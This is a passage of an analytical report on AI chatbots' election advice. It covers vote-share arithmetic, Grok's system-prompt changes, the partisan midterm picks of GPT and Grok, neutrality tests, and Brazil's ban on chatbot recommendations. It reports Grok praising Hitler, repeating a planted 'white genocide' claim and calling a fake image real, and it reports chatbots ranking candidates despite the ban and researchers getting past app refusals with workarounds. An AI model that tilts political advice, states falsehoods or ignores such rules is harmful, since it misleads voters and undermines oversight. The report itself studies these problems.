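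Copying on this scale would be hard to detect by comparing voters' choices. Karge shows that when the adviser is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two voters' choices equals the square of the share who copy the adviser. If 17% copy, the correlation is less than 0.03.

The formula counts people as following advice only if it changes their choice, so it excludes those who copy the advice but would have made the same choice anyway. Of the 20 people who copied the wrong adviser, about 12 would have been right on their own, so the adviser changed about 12 votes. In the heavy-use case, 10% of all voters follow the advice. If they all received the same wrong advice, they would turn a 60-to-40 majority into a tie. With modest use, 0.5% of voters follow, enough to cancel out a lead of one percentage point.

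The theorem also assumes there is a right answer, and a choice between parties usually doesn't have one. Two people with different values can vote for opposing parties and both be correct by their own standards. The theorem is more useful for factual mistakes, such as an assistant telling everyone that a referendum would abolish a benefit it would actually preserve. An assistant that recommends many different parties is not a single opinion leader, so only the mistakes its users share, such as a surplus of recommendations for one party, act like the wrong adviser in this example.

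### The gain from better-informed votes

When voters know less, the same calculation shows that copying the adviser makes the majority more likely to be right. The table gives how often a majority of 101 voters is right, with and without 20 of them copying an adviser who is right 90% of the time.

| Each voter's own accuracy | All decide independently | 20 copy the adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 89% |
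| 55% | 84% | 91% |
| 60% | 98% | 93% |

The adviser helps this group if its members are right less than about 57% of the time on their own. In a very large electorate of independent voters, the break-even point is close to 50%, because the majority is almost always right when each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But voters who rely on the same rumour or misleading campaign may be right less than half the time. A very large electorate whose voters are right only 49% of the time is almost certain to decide wrongly, but if a fifth of its voters copied the adviser, it would decide correctly 90% of the time.

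In the German audit, Gemini's advice on party choice would have helped about four respondents for every one it harmed, by Atkinson and Saproza's measure. In the modest-use case, 50,000 people follow the advice. If they were like the Germans whose vote differed from Gemini's choice, about 40,000 would vote for a party closer to their views on the three issues and 10,000 for one further away. The tilt towards one party would account for 5,000 votes.

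That is a good argument for giving advice instead of refusing, but it doesn't justify the surplus of AfD recommendations. An assistant without that surplus would keep most of the gains and avoid some of the losses.

### Repeated exposure, rival campaigns and unequal follow rates

The formula counts each person once, however often they ask. If each voter had five conversations about the election, and each conversation persuaded 3% of the people not yet persuaded, the total follow rate would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, nearly five times the central estimate. The actual rate would probably be lower, because people who resist the first recommendation are likely to resist the next, and because the British VAA effect more than halved in under two weeks. Without an experiment that follows the same users through a campaign, 14% is better as an upper limit than as an estimate.

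Rival campaigns could reduce a default's effect. Gelman and colleagues suggest that campaigns put more effort into places where a vote is more likely to be decisive and where spending changes more votes, though each side also reacts to the other. A party that is losing votes to an assistant's default might therefore spend more to win them back, but only if it notices the loss. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so even the one-point shift in the heavy-use case could easily go undetected. An audit is more likely than polls to reveal the tilt, so if nobody has audited the assistant, an analyst shouldn't assume that rivals will cancel out its effect.

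The largest error may come from using a single follow rate for everyone. Suppose a million people ask for advice, a quarter of them are undecided, and 6% of the undecided follow it while decided voters ignore it. The average follow rate is 1.5%, so a 10-point gap seems to move 1,500 votes. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if all the changed recommendations go to decided voters, to 6,000, if they all go to undecided voters and the gap in that group is therefore 40 points. Applying the formula to each group separately and adding the results corrects this error, but requires an audit that reports the gap for each group.

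The follow rate may also depend on the party. Most of Gemini's surplus AfD recommendations went to people already on the right, who might accept the advice more readily than left-wing voters would. But Atkinson and Saproza mention the stigma of voting for the AfD, which could make these voters less willing to follow the advice. If stigma reduced the follow rate for AfD recommendations from 3% to 1%, the AfD would gain only a third as many votes from the same gap in advice share.

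## Who can change an assistant's defaults

An assistant's developer controls most of the layers that shape its political answers, but businesses that build products on the model, governments, publishers, campaigns and users can also affect those answers.

| Who | What they can change | How fast | Would outsiders notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Training, system prompt, search, refusal rules | Hours for a prompt, usually months for a new model | Mostly only if the change is crude or the prompt is public |
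| Company building on the model | Choice of model, its own prompt and sources | Hours to days | Rarely |
| Government | Conditions for selling to it, and laws | Months to years | They would see the rule, but not its effect on answers |
| Publishers and campaigns | The pages that a search finds | As soon as a search picks up the page | They can read the pages, but only testing shows the effect |
| User | Their own conversation | At once | No, but it affects nobody else |

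### Developers, and the example of Grok

The best-documented changes to an assistant's defaults are those to Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), because Musk complains about its answers in public and xAI has published many of its system prompts. In 2025, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to WBUR (2025), and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his.

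The New York Times measured the combined effect of such fixes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By July 11, 2025, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). A version for businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. A few sentences in a prompt can therefore shift many answers within days, though not always in the direction the owner wants.

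Employees can also change an assistant's defaults. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan, 2025). Reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live (The Decoder, 2025). In May, another employee inserted a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the instruction.

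In July xAI instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). It also told Grok to be "politically incorrect". Within days Grok had praised Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, but restored a version of it on July 15.

Reading the published prompt would not have revealed every lean, because a lean can arise without anyone writing it down or even wanting it. Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its system prompt didn't tell it to (The Decoder). xAI explained, in a statement Willison quotes, that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company then added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

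Some attempts to give an assistant a political lean fail. The right-wing platform Gab says it built its model Arya with "conservative principles", but The Decoder reports that in a Washington Post test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. In November 2025, several users posted screenshots of Grok recommending Democrats after they showed it their ballots. PJ Media (2025), a conservative outlet, collected the screenshots, but its own writer got no specific recommendation for Virginia or New York.

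### Companies that build on someone else's model

A business that builds its chatbot on another company's model can add its own instructions, but its choice of model may influence the chatbot's voting advice most.

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races in the US midterm elections. It asked about each race three times through the programming interface, with web search on, and told the models to name one candidate without giving them any information about the voter. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that, among answers naming a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. The local electorate made only a limited difference. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican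 in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (Bot Mutiny, *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds*, 2026).

Those percentages leave out refusals. Counting all 1,437 answers from each model gives the advice shares:

| Model | Democrat | Republican | Other answers | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 2% | 1% | 22% |
| Grok 4.7 | 6% | 66% | 2% | 26% |

If a business replaced GPT with Grok in a product that passed these answers on to users, the Democrats' share of voting advice would fall by 69 points, even if the business wrote no political instructions. That drop is larger than the 50-point gap assumed for deliberate steering, though it would probably be smaller for voters who described their views.

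The result also doesn't carry over directly to the apps most people use. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that ChatGPT and the Grok app both refused the same question, and that OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. But Parikh later used simple workarounds to get recommendations from the apps, and these largely matched the earlier ones, so the refusals seem to hide the lean rather than remove it.

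These two models leaned in opposite directions, unlike the four chatbots in the Dutch audit, but ChatGPT's popularity would limit how far their leanings offset each other. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* estimates that 70% to 85% of people who ask assistants about the US parties or the midterms use ChatGPT.

Businesses that use another company's model often can't correct leanings in the model itself. When the US government proposed making its contractors responsible for a model's neutrality, a contractors' coalition replied that such businesses generally can't guarantee it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the data company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for someone else's model.

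### Governments

The proposal followed from an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, under which developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgments by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A vendor that breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time pays the cost of removing the model.

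The order applies only to federal purchases and states that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately, so it doesn't directly regulate the version of ChatGPT a voter uses at home. It could still affect the advice that voter gets if a company trains one model for both federal and private customers.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It directs vendors to measure political bias and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

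Agencies have since taken different approaches. After companies objected, the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, removed from its new contract clause the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The clause now requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run its own tests for bias and stop using the model at any time. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. This would quickly reveal some changes that the contractor knows about, but to the government rather than to voters. The Pentagon kept the original principles and put them into contract templates in October 2026, with a memo calling compliance mandatory (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

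It is hard to tell whether the order has changed any answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both published bias tests in the months after the order, and *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) describes companies facing strong political pressure. But Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so the order can't be why that training started.

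A neutrality rule also gives the government some power over what counts as neutral. The order's example of a dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". In December 2026 Vice President Vance warned that the people building AI would push their politics into its answers. In the opinion piece *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) objects that Vance seemed to spare Musk, the one owner caught doing so.

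### Publishers and campaigns

An assistant's web searches can bring publishers' pages into its answers, even though publishers can't rewrite its instructions. In Convovo's test, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action appeared in 23%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia and on news outlets that have content deals with OpenAI (IBTimes UK, *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, 2026).

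Grok's recommendations seem to depend heavily on these pages. When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because both changes were made at once, this result can't isolate the effect of search. However, Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused in 27 of 30 cases without web access. It also reports that the researchers found extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests, so the sources may not fully explain its recommendations.

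Campaigns have begun to write pages with assistants in mind. In July 2026 Evertune, which sells services to help brands appear in chatbot answers, ran 63,000 prompts through six assistants, including some about the Georgia Senate race between Democrat Jon Ossoff and Republican Mike Collins. The assistants repeatedly cited Ossoff's issue pages, which were detailed and clearly labelled, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. But on the economy, they reproduced the Republican message more coherently than the Democratic one. Evertune advised campaigns to publish explainers that start from a voter's problem and to frame each issue the same way everywhere.

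A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the study, and Evertune sells the remedy it recommends. The study also counted citations, which don't show that an answer favoured Ossoff or won him votes. News outlets and similar third-party sites made up about 86% of ChatGPT's sources on the midterms, compared with 41% across all of Evertune's prompts. Campaign websites therefore made up a fairly small share.

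In June 2026, Run for Something, which recruits progressive candidates, launched CampSight, a tool it had already used to analyse over 300,000 conversations (Run for Something (2026)). CampSight shows campaigns how chatbots describe them and their opponents, which sources the chatbots use, and what to change. It suggested clearer wording and extra website code to Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for the Missouri state house, according to the Times of San Diego. CampSight's technical lead, Jordan Haines, recommends question-and-answer pages and detailed policy positions, and says that chatbots cite local news more often than national news (WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns*).

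Run for Something's most prominent case study is Tom Steyer, who spent more than $200 million and finished third in California's primary for governor. Chatbots ranked him sixth on the cost of living and on education funding. The case study presents the rankings as contributing to his defeat, but they may only have reflected his existing reputation with voters.

Leaving a candidate out altogether is probably more damaging. For a while, chatbots that Run for Something tested did not list the Democrat running for the US Senate in Mississippi. The group's cofounder, Amanda Litman, blamed a lack of well-structured information, not censorship. Chatbots' answers also tend to omit pages behind paywalls and outlets that block AI companies' software, so when a newspaper protects its reporting, the answer may draw only on sources that publish for free. A single page probably has the most influence in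 small local races, where there are few others to find.

### Users

Users can change the advice they receive faster than anyone else can, but only for themselves. They can describe their priorities, choose another assistant or turn off search. They may also change the advice without meaning to. MIT researchers tested a dozen models during the 2024 campaign and found that answers were sensitive to what users revealed about themselves (Fortune (2025)). Users can't see how much of an answer came from what they revealed and how much came from the default.

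### What the companies aim for and how they test it

OpenAI says it aims to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that the model should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user, and that the company accepts no political ads. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than earlier models in OpenAI's own evaluation.

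Anthropic wants Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and rigour. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. Anthropic has published the method and questions so that others can repeat the test.

The test uses pairs of prompts, one written from a left-leaning perspective and one from a right-leaning perspective, and an automated grader compares the replies (Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*). A model that defended one position at length and the other in a single sentence would score poorly.

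A perfect score on a test that compares paired replies doesn't mean that advice shares are balanced. Suppose 300 of 1,000 voters are clearly closer to Party A, 300 are clearly closer to Party B, and 400 are halfway between. An assistant that recommends the closer party, and Party A to everyone halfway between, gives Party A an advice share of 70%. It could still score 100% by writing equally good essays for both parties, because the test doesn't count recommendations. Grok 4 scored 96% on this test in November 2025, and a later Grok model nearly always chose Republicans in Convovo's test. These were different versions, but the same model could produce both results.

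Other neutrality tests rank the models very differently. The Washington Post counted how often models gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both (Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*). The research company Vetto had a simulated user talk to each model for 26 to 30 messages, and a panel of models judged whether the tested model stayed neutral.

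| Model | Gave both sides (Washington Post) | Passed (Vetto) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 27% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% at most | 34% |

Gemini came first in one test and last in the other. It may give balanced answers to single questions but give in to a persistent user. The Post also limited the length of answers, which may have left some models no room to present a second side. A company could truthfully advertise whichever score suits it, and an election authority could not learn from any of these scores how often the assistant recommends each party.

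### How worrying company control is

There are good reasons to doubt that the largest companies will deliberately favour a party. They sell to people of all political views and to governments run by different parties over time, and complaints of bias can become a serious business risk. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted significantly with politics in Washington. Grok's most extreme answers attracted attention within days, and xAI backed down, at least temporarily. None of the six assistants in Evertune's study named a candidate when asked whom to vote for, though Haines found chatbots "surprisingly willing" to make recommendations.

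These restraints only work if someone notices the change. Grok's changes were easy to notice because its answers were absurd, its prompts were published and its owner announced his intentions. A tilt between two similar parties would be harder to notice, because each answer would still be plausible and each voter sees only their own. In February 2026, Google's AI suddenly began answering election questions in incognito mode with plain links instead of written summaries. CyberScoop reports that researchers could document this because it happened between two rounds of a study. The change was presumably a precaution, but a harmful one could have been made just as quietly.

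Commercial pressure is also a weak protection against accidental tilts, because a company can't correct a tilt it hasn't measured. On balance, a moderate, unnoticed tilt in a popular assistant is a more realistic concern than a secret campaign for one party, and it could matter more than open partisanship in a less popular assistant. If ChatGPT gives 75% of all AI voting advice and Grok gives 5%, a 10-point tilt in ChatGPT changes a party's share of all the advice by 7.5 points, while a 50-point tilt in Grok changes it by 2.5 points.

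## Refusing to recommend: company rules and Brazil's ban

The surest way to stop an assistant's recommendations from favouring a party is to have it make none. AI companies have tried this voluntarily, and in March 2026 Brazil made it compulsory. Tests in Brazil found that chatbots often declined to say whom to vote for but then ranked the candidates in some way. Some chatbots still suggested a candidate.

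### Company rules from 2024 to 2026

Before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even to users who asked. In the rules they published in 2026, companies mostly promise fairness rather than refusal to recommend candidates. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, and Anthropic's system prompt lets Claude decline to share political opinions but doesn't require it to. For *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), AFP asked companies about their chatbots' answers on the Brazilian election. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "trained not to favour candidates", and Google replied that Gemini responds to users' prompts and that its answers don't necessarily reflect the company's views. These statements leave room for recommendations, because an assistant could name the best-matching candidate for each voter without favouring anyone.

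Apps such as ChatGPT and Grok often refuse to recommend how to vote. In Convovo's test, however, models from the same companies usually answered through the programming interface, so products that other businesses build on these models may not refuse.

### What Brazil's electoral court prohibited

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises elections and rules on disputes about them. Its president, Cármen Lúcia, warned in January 2026 that chatbots could contaminate the October vote. After a public hearing in February, the judges unanimously approved new rules on March 2.

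The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns or parties. It also bars them from expressing opinions, recommending a vote, or favouring or disfavouring anyone in the election, directly or indirectly. Both bans apply even when the user asks. Nunes Marques, the judge who presented the rules, said they were meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote.

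It is fairly easy to tell whether a chatbot has recommended a candidate, but much harder to tell whether it has prioritised one or favoured one indirectly, because any list has to start with somebody. ARTIGO 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, found advances in the court's new campaign rules but also ambiguities and gaps. Michelotti and Dourado (2026), in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, point out that the rules don't define chatbots or generative AI, and don't deal with AI companions or with small AI services that have no representation in Brazil.

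It was also unclear how the court would enforce the ban. The electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser explained in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* (2026) that the court's resolutions can't create new penalties. Another lawyer, Diogo Rais, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but the rules set no amount and a company could challenge the fine.

Neisser says electoral courts can take down content within an hour or two, partly because they have worked with social media platforms since 2018. They had no such relationship with OpenAI. Even fast removal would help little, because most chatbot answers are private and the voter has read them before anyone could complain.

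João Victor Archegas, a researcher at the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), warned that companies might have to make structural changes to their systems, because making a separate version of a model for one election is difficult. Adding an instruction to a system prompt is much easier, but models don't follow every instruction reliably.

### Tests from March to July

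The fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos (2026) published transcripts from March in which a chatbot ranked presidential hopefuls on several criteria. The chatbot then offered to rank them on others, such as intelligence, authoritarianism and chance of winning.

When AFP asked chatbots in April who the best candidates would be, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked them. ChatGPT's "technically" best options included Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, who had ruled out running. President Lula came between second and fifth, while his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, came last or did not appear. AFP's tests showed that chatbots ranked candidates despite the ban, but not how often they did so.

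ITS Rio tried to measure that in a series of tests on seven chatbots. Its *Boca de IA* (2026) describes the May round, in which researchers opened a new free account with each chatbot and asked every question in a new conversation. The 12 questions included whom to vote for, who would be the best president for health or the economy, and who would be the best governor in each of five states. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reports that the July round covered governors in all 27 states. The table shows the share of answers that ITS Rio classified as ranking candidates.

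| Chatbot | March, before the ban | May | July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

ITS Rio stresses that ranking increased between March and May, although the ban was meant to reduce it. The increase came entirely from Meta AI, while the average for the other six chatbots fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Meta AI had blocked all electoral questions in March, and ITS Rio thinks its change may be explained by Meta replacing the underlying model in April. If so, Meta AI stopped refusing as a side effect of an upgrade, shortly after the law had made refusal compulsory.

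The samples for each chatbot are also very small. The May percentages are consistent with 11 relevant answers per chatbot. If that is the sample size, one answer changes a score by about nine points, and Claude's rise from 17% to 55% amounts to about four answers.

July's average was higher partly because that round had proportionally more questions about governors. Chatbots ranked candidates in 93% of answers about governors and 81% of answers about the presidency. With May's mix of questions, the July average would have been about 86%, still higher than May's.

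All of these figures count more than recommendations. ITS Rio includes any ordered list, whatever the order is based on, and any answer that highlights one candidate or mentions only a few without explaining why. Claude scored 100% in July because, each time it was asked for the best candidate, it began by declining to give an opinion but then gave an overview of the candidates in some order. The headline of Alves (2026), *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas*, describes all such answers as violations. That is correct only if the courts read the ban as broadly as ITS Rio does, and ITS Rio acknowledged in May that there was no settled case law.

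Eko, an international corporate-accountability organisation, tested whether chatbots would recommend a candidate who suited the user. Between June 24 and July 1, its researchers posed as a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral Brazilian voter. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that the researchers put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. That makes 300 answers if they asked each question once.

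*Alucinação eleitoral* (Diário da Região, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly recommended candidates who matched the user's profile. Grok, for example, suggested Flávio Bolsonaro to the conservative and Lula to the progressive. A voting advice application (VAA) does roughly the same thing, which doesn't necessarily help either side overall. But Brazil's ban makes no exception for recommendations that fit the voter.

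### From the compliance plans to the vote

The March rules also required internet companies to file compliance plans with measurable indicators and deadlines. The court set the terms for these plans only on July 27, in *Portaria nº 463 de 27 de julho de 2026* (TSE, 2026), which explicitly includes generative AI services. Eleven platforms had filed plans by September 3, a month before the first round of voting. The plans mention labels for AI content and ways to avoid recommending votes, according to *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026).

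On September 2, the court's unit on disinformation told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to recommend candidates. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) calls that assessment too generous, citing a new study of eight chatbots. Three days later, Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026) reported that prosecutors were investigating the big technology companies and had asked the court about its meetings with AI platforms. The prosecutors had also signed a cooperation agreement with ITS Rio for the election (MPF's *Acordo de Mútua Cooperação Técnica, Científica e Operacional* (2026)), and ITS Rio's May report is evidence in one of their case files.

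The court's unit and ITS Rio could both be right about the same answers, depending on what counts as recommending. An answer that declines to choose for voters and then lists the candidates in order complies with the ban if recommending means telling voters whom to choose, but breaks it if ordering the candidates is enough.

A much larger study appeared in late September. Panho (2026) reports in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* that it covered 18,360 answers in 1,679 conversations with Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Grok, and found that the tools suggested candidates. The conversations averaged about 11 answers each, whereas ITS Rio asked only one question per conversation and so couldn't have detected a tool that refused at first but suggested a candidate later.

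Two days before the first round on October 4, the Brazilian university and think tank FGV reported that chatbots avoided telling people how to vote but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) notes that this is not a sign of political preference. Alphabetical order would have put Flávio Bolsonaro first, by either first name or surname, so the order probably reflected something else, such as opinion polls or Lula's position as president.

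Archegas (2026) reports in *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* that by then the electoral courts had interpreted the new AI rules in some novel ways and were having difficulty applying them. The tests recorded only what chatbots answered, so they can't show whether the ban changed any votes.

### Why refusing can be a good idea

If an assistant never names a party, every party's advice share is zero, so its recommendations move no votes, whatever its reach and follow rate. Refusing to recommend protects against tilts that nobody has measured or even suspects, and it prevents correlated errors in the recommendations.

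A narrow refusal rule is also easy to check, because an auditor only needs to read the answer to see whether it names a party. Judging whether an assistant recommends the AfD too often requires voter profiles, party positions and a defensible matching rule. Refusal may also be what most people want, at least in the US, judging by YouGov's survey.

These advantages depend on the assistant refusing almost every time. Suppose an assistant would recommend Party A to 40% of users and Party B to another 40%, favouring neither. A refusal rule then blocks 75% of the recommendations for A and 95% of those for B. Party A's advice share falls to 10% and Party B's to 2%. The rule has reduced the total amount of advice but created an 8-point gap between the parties.

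### What a refusal leaves in place

An assistant can decline to recommend anyone and still make the choice fairly obvious. In February, according to mundo1phone's blog post *How will chatbots and AI-generated content influence the 2026 elections in Brazil?* (2026), ChatGPT declined to tell a user whom to vote for. It then described Lula as the stronger candidate for people who prioritise administrative experience and broad social policies, and matched Flávio Bolsonaro to those who want a conservative agenda, security and less state intervention. A voter who cares most about security would probably take that as advice to vote for Bolsonaro.

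A fair comparison should still move fewer votes towards one party than a tilted recommendation does, but a comparison can be lopsided even without an explicit opinion. When asked in May for the best presidential candidate, Perplexity cited odds from Polymarket, a foreign betting site, that put Flávio Bolsonaro ahead at about 44% to Lula's 38%, alongside polls in which Lula led the first round. Brazil had banned trading in election bets the month before. ITS Rio argues that quoting such odds implicitly ranks the candidates. Few of the chatbots mentioned the candidates with the lowest poll numbers, so a voter who might have preferred one of them may never have learned that candidate was running.

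An assistant that refuses to recommend a candidate can also still get facts wrong. In the Eko study, 24% of Meta AI's answers were partly or completely wrong, compared with 12% for ChatGPT and Grok and 8% for Gemini (Lopes). Meta AI wrongly said that former president Jair Bolsonaro had been neither convicted nor jailed. AFP reported that Grok told users a fake image of Flávio Bolsonaro with a banker under investigation for fraud was real. The research centre InternetLab found that generative AI tools were reinforcing distrust of the electoral system (Mori, 2026, *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*).

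Refusal also hurts voters, probably most of all those who know least about politics, since they stood to gain the most from Gemini's advice in the German audit. Voters with time and interest can read the manifestos instead, but others may fall back on the candidates they have already heard of, which would help incumbents and famous candidates.

If only some companies refuse, voters may also take their questions to a worse adviser. In the earlier example, ChatGPT gives 75% of all AI voting advice and Grok gives 5%, so a 50-point tilt in Grok changes a party's share of all the advice by 2.5 points. If ChatGPT starts refusing and a fifth of its users ask Grok instead, Grok will advise 20% of the original advice-seekers, and its tilt will change the party's share by 10 points. Nobody knows how many people would switch, but the risk is a good reason to prefer a rule that applies to every assistant.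 Even Brazil's ban may not reach them all, because it is hard to enforce against services with no presence in the country.

A refusal is also a default that someone has chosen. Meta decided that its assistant would block electoral questions, and voters had no say when the blocking stopped. Refusal changes which voters get help and where they look for it next, even though it can look neutral because it adds nothing to the conversation.

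### How to judge a refusal rule

A good rule treats all parties alike. To check this, an auditor can ask identical questions about each candidate, vary the wording, and compare how often the assistant refuses. The test needs far more answers than ITS Rio collected in its early rounds, because with 100 answers for each of two candidates and a refusal rate of around 90%, chance alone can produce a difference of about eight points. The auditor should include local races, since the chatbots ranked candidates for governor more often than candidates for president, and ITS Rio found more factual errors in those answers (Terra). The auditor should also repeat the test after every model update, because Meta AI went from one extreme to the other in two months.

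What a chatbot offers voters instead of a recommendation also matters. In May, DeepSeek declined several requests about state elections and suggested comparing the candidates' plans and consulting the electoral authorities. Gemini referred to the authorities in 58% of its answers, more than any other chatbot, but gave no direct link and usually ranked the candidates anyway.

The court launched its own AI assistant in September, according to Agência Brasil's *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações das eleições* (2026). It answers questions about voting, absences, poll workers and election rules. This helps people who want to know how to vote, but not people who can't decide between two candidates. Voters lose much less from a refusal if the assistant directs them to a tool that helps them compare the candidates. An assistant can also give advice in ways that limit its own influence.

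Someone outside the company has to check whether the rule works, using a published definition of a violation. In Brazil, the compliance plans must contain measurable indicators, but the companies write the plans themselves. In *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, Nascimento (2026) argued in August that Brazil had a rule but no public tests of whether chatbots complied with it.

ITS Rio partly fills that gap. It collects chatbots' answers daily and shares the archive with researchers, journalists and public institutions on request (ITS Rio). But it collects them through programming interfaces, so the archive may miss refusals that appear only in the apps. A regulator that relied on it alone could accuse a company of giving advice that app users never see. Before imposing a fine, the regulator would need to repeat the test in the app and decide whether a list that starts with Lula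 counts as a recommendation.

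## Giving advice in ways that limit the adviser's influence

Refusing to recommend a party leaves voters without help, while recommending one gives the company behind the assistant some influence over their votes. Designs in between include sending the voter to a voting advice application (VAA), answering only from checked documents, and leaving the choice of party to a published formula. Of these, the formula probably offers the best trade-off between helping voters and limiting the company's influence, although the evidence comes from small experiments on VAAs, not general-purpose assistants.

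### One voter's question under two designs

When the Los Angeles woman interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer asked for progressive groups and strategic options, Claude linked to voter guides and described each race. It said that to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, she should vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, rather than city council member Nithya Raman.

Suppose her assistant had instead asked for her views on a fixed set of statements, passed her answers to a published matching rule and explained the result. The table compares who makes each decision.

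| Decision | Claude's answer | Published matching rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political starting point | The voter, who asked for progressive groups | The voter, who answers the statements |
| Which issues count | Claude and the guides it found | The editors who chose the statements, and the voter, who weights them |
| Where candidates stand | Claude, from training and web pages | The candidates, with checks by the editors |
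| How to combine the issues | Claude | The tool's maker, who publishes the formula |
| Whether to vote tactically | The voter set the goal and Claude judged how to reach it | The voter |
| How to explain the result | Claude | The assistant |

Anthropic's defaults affect every row of the middle column except the first. With the published rule, the assistant's defaults directly affect only the explanation.

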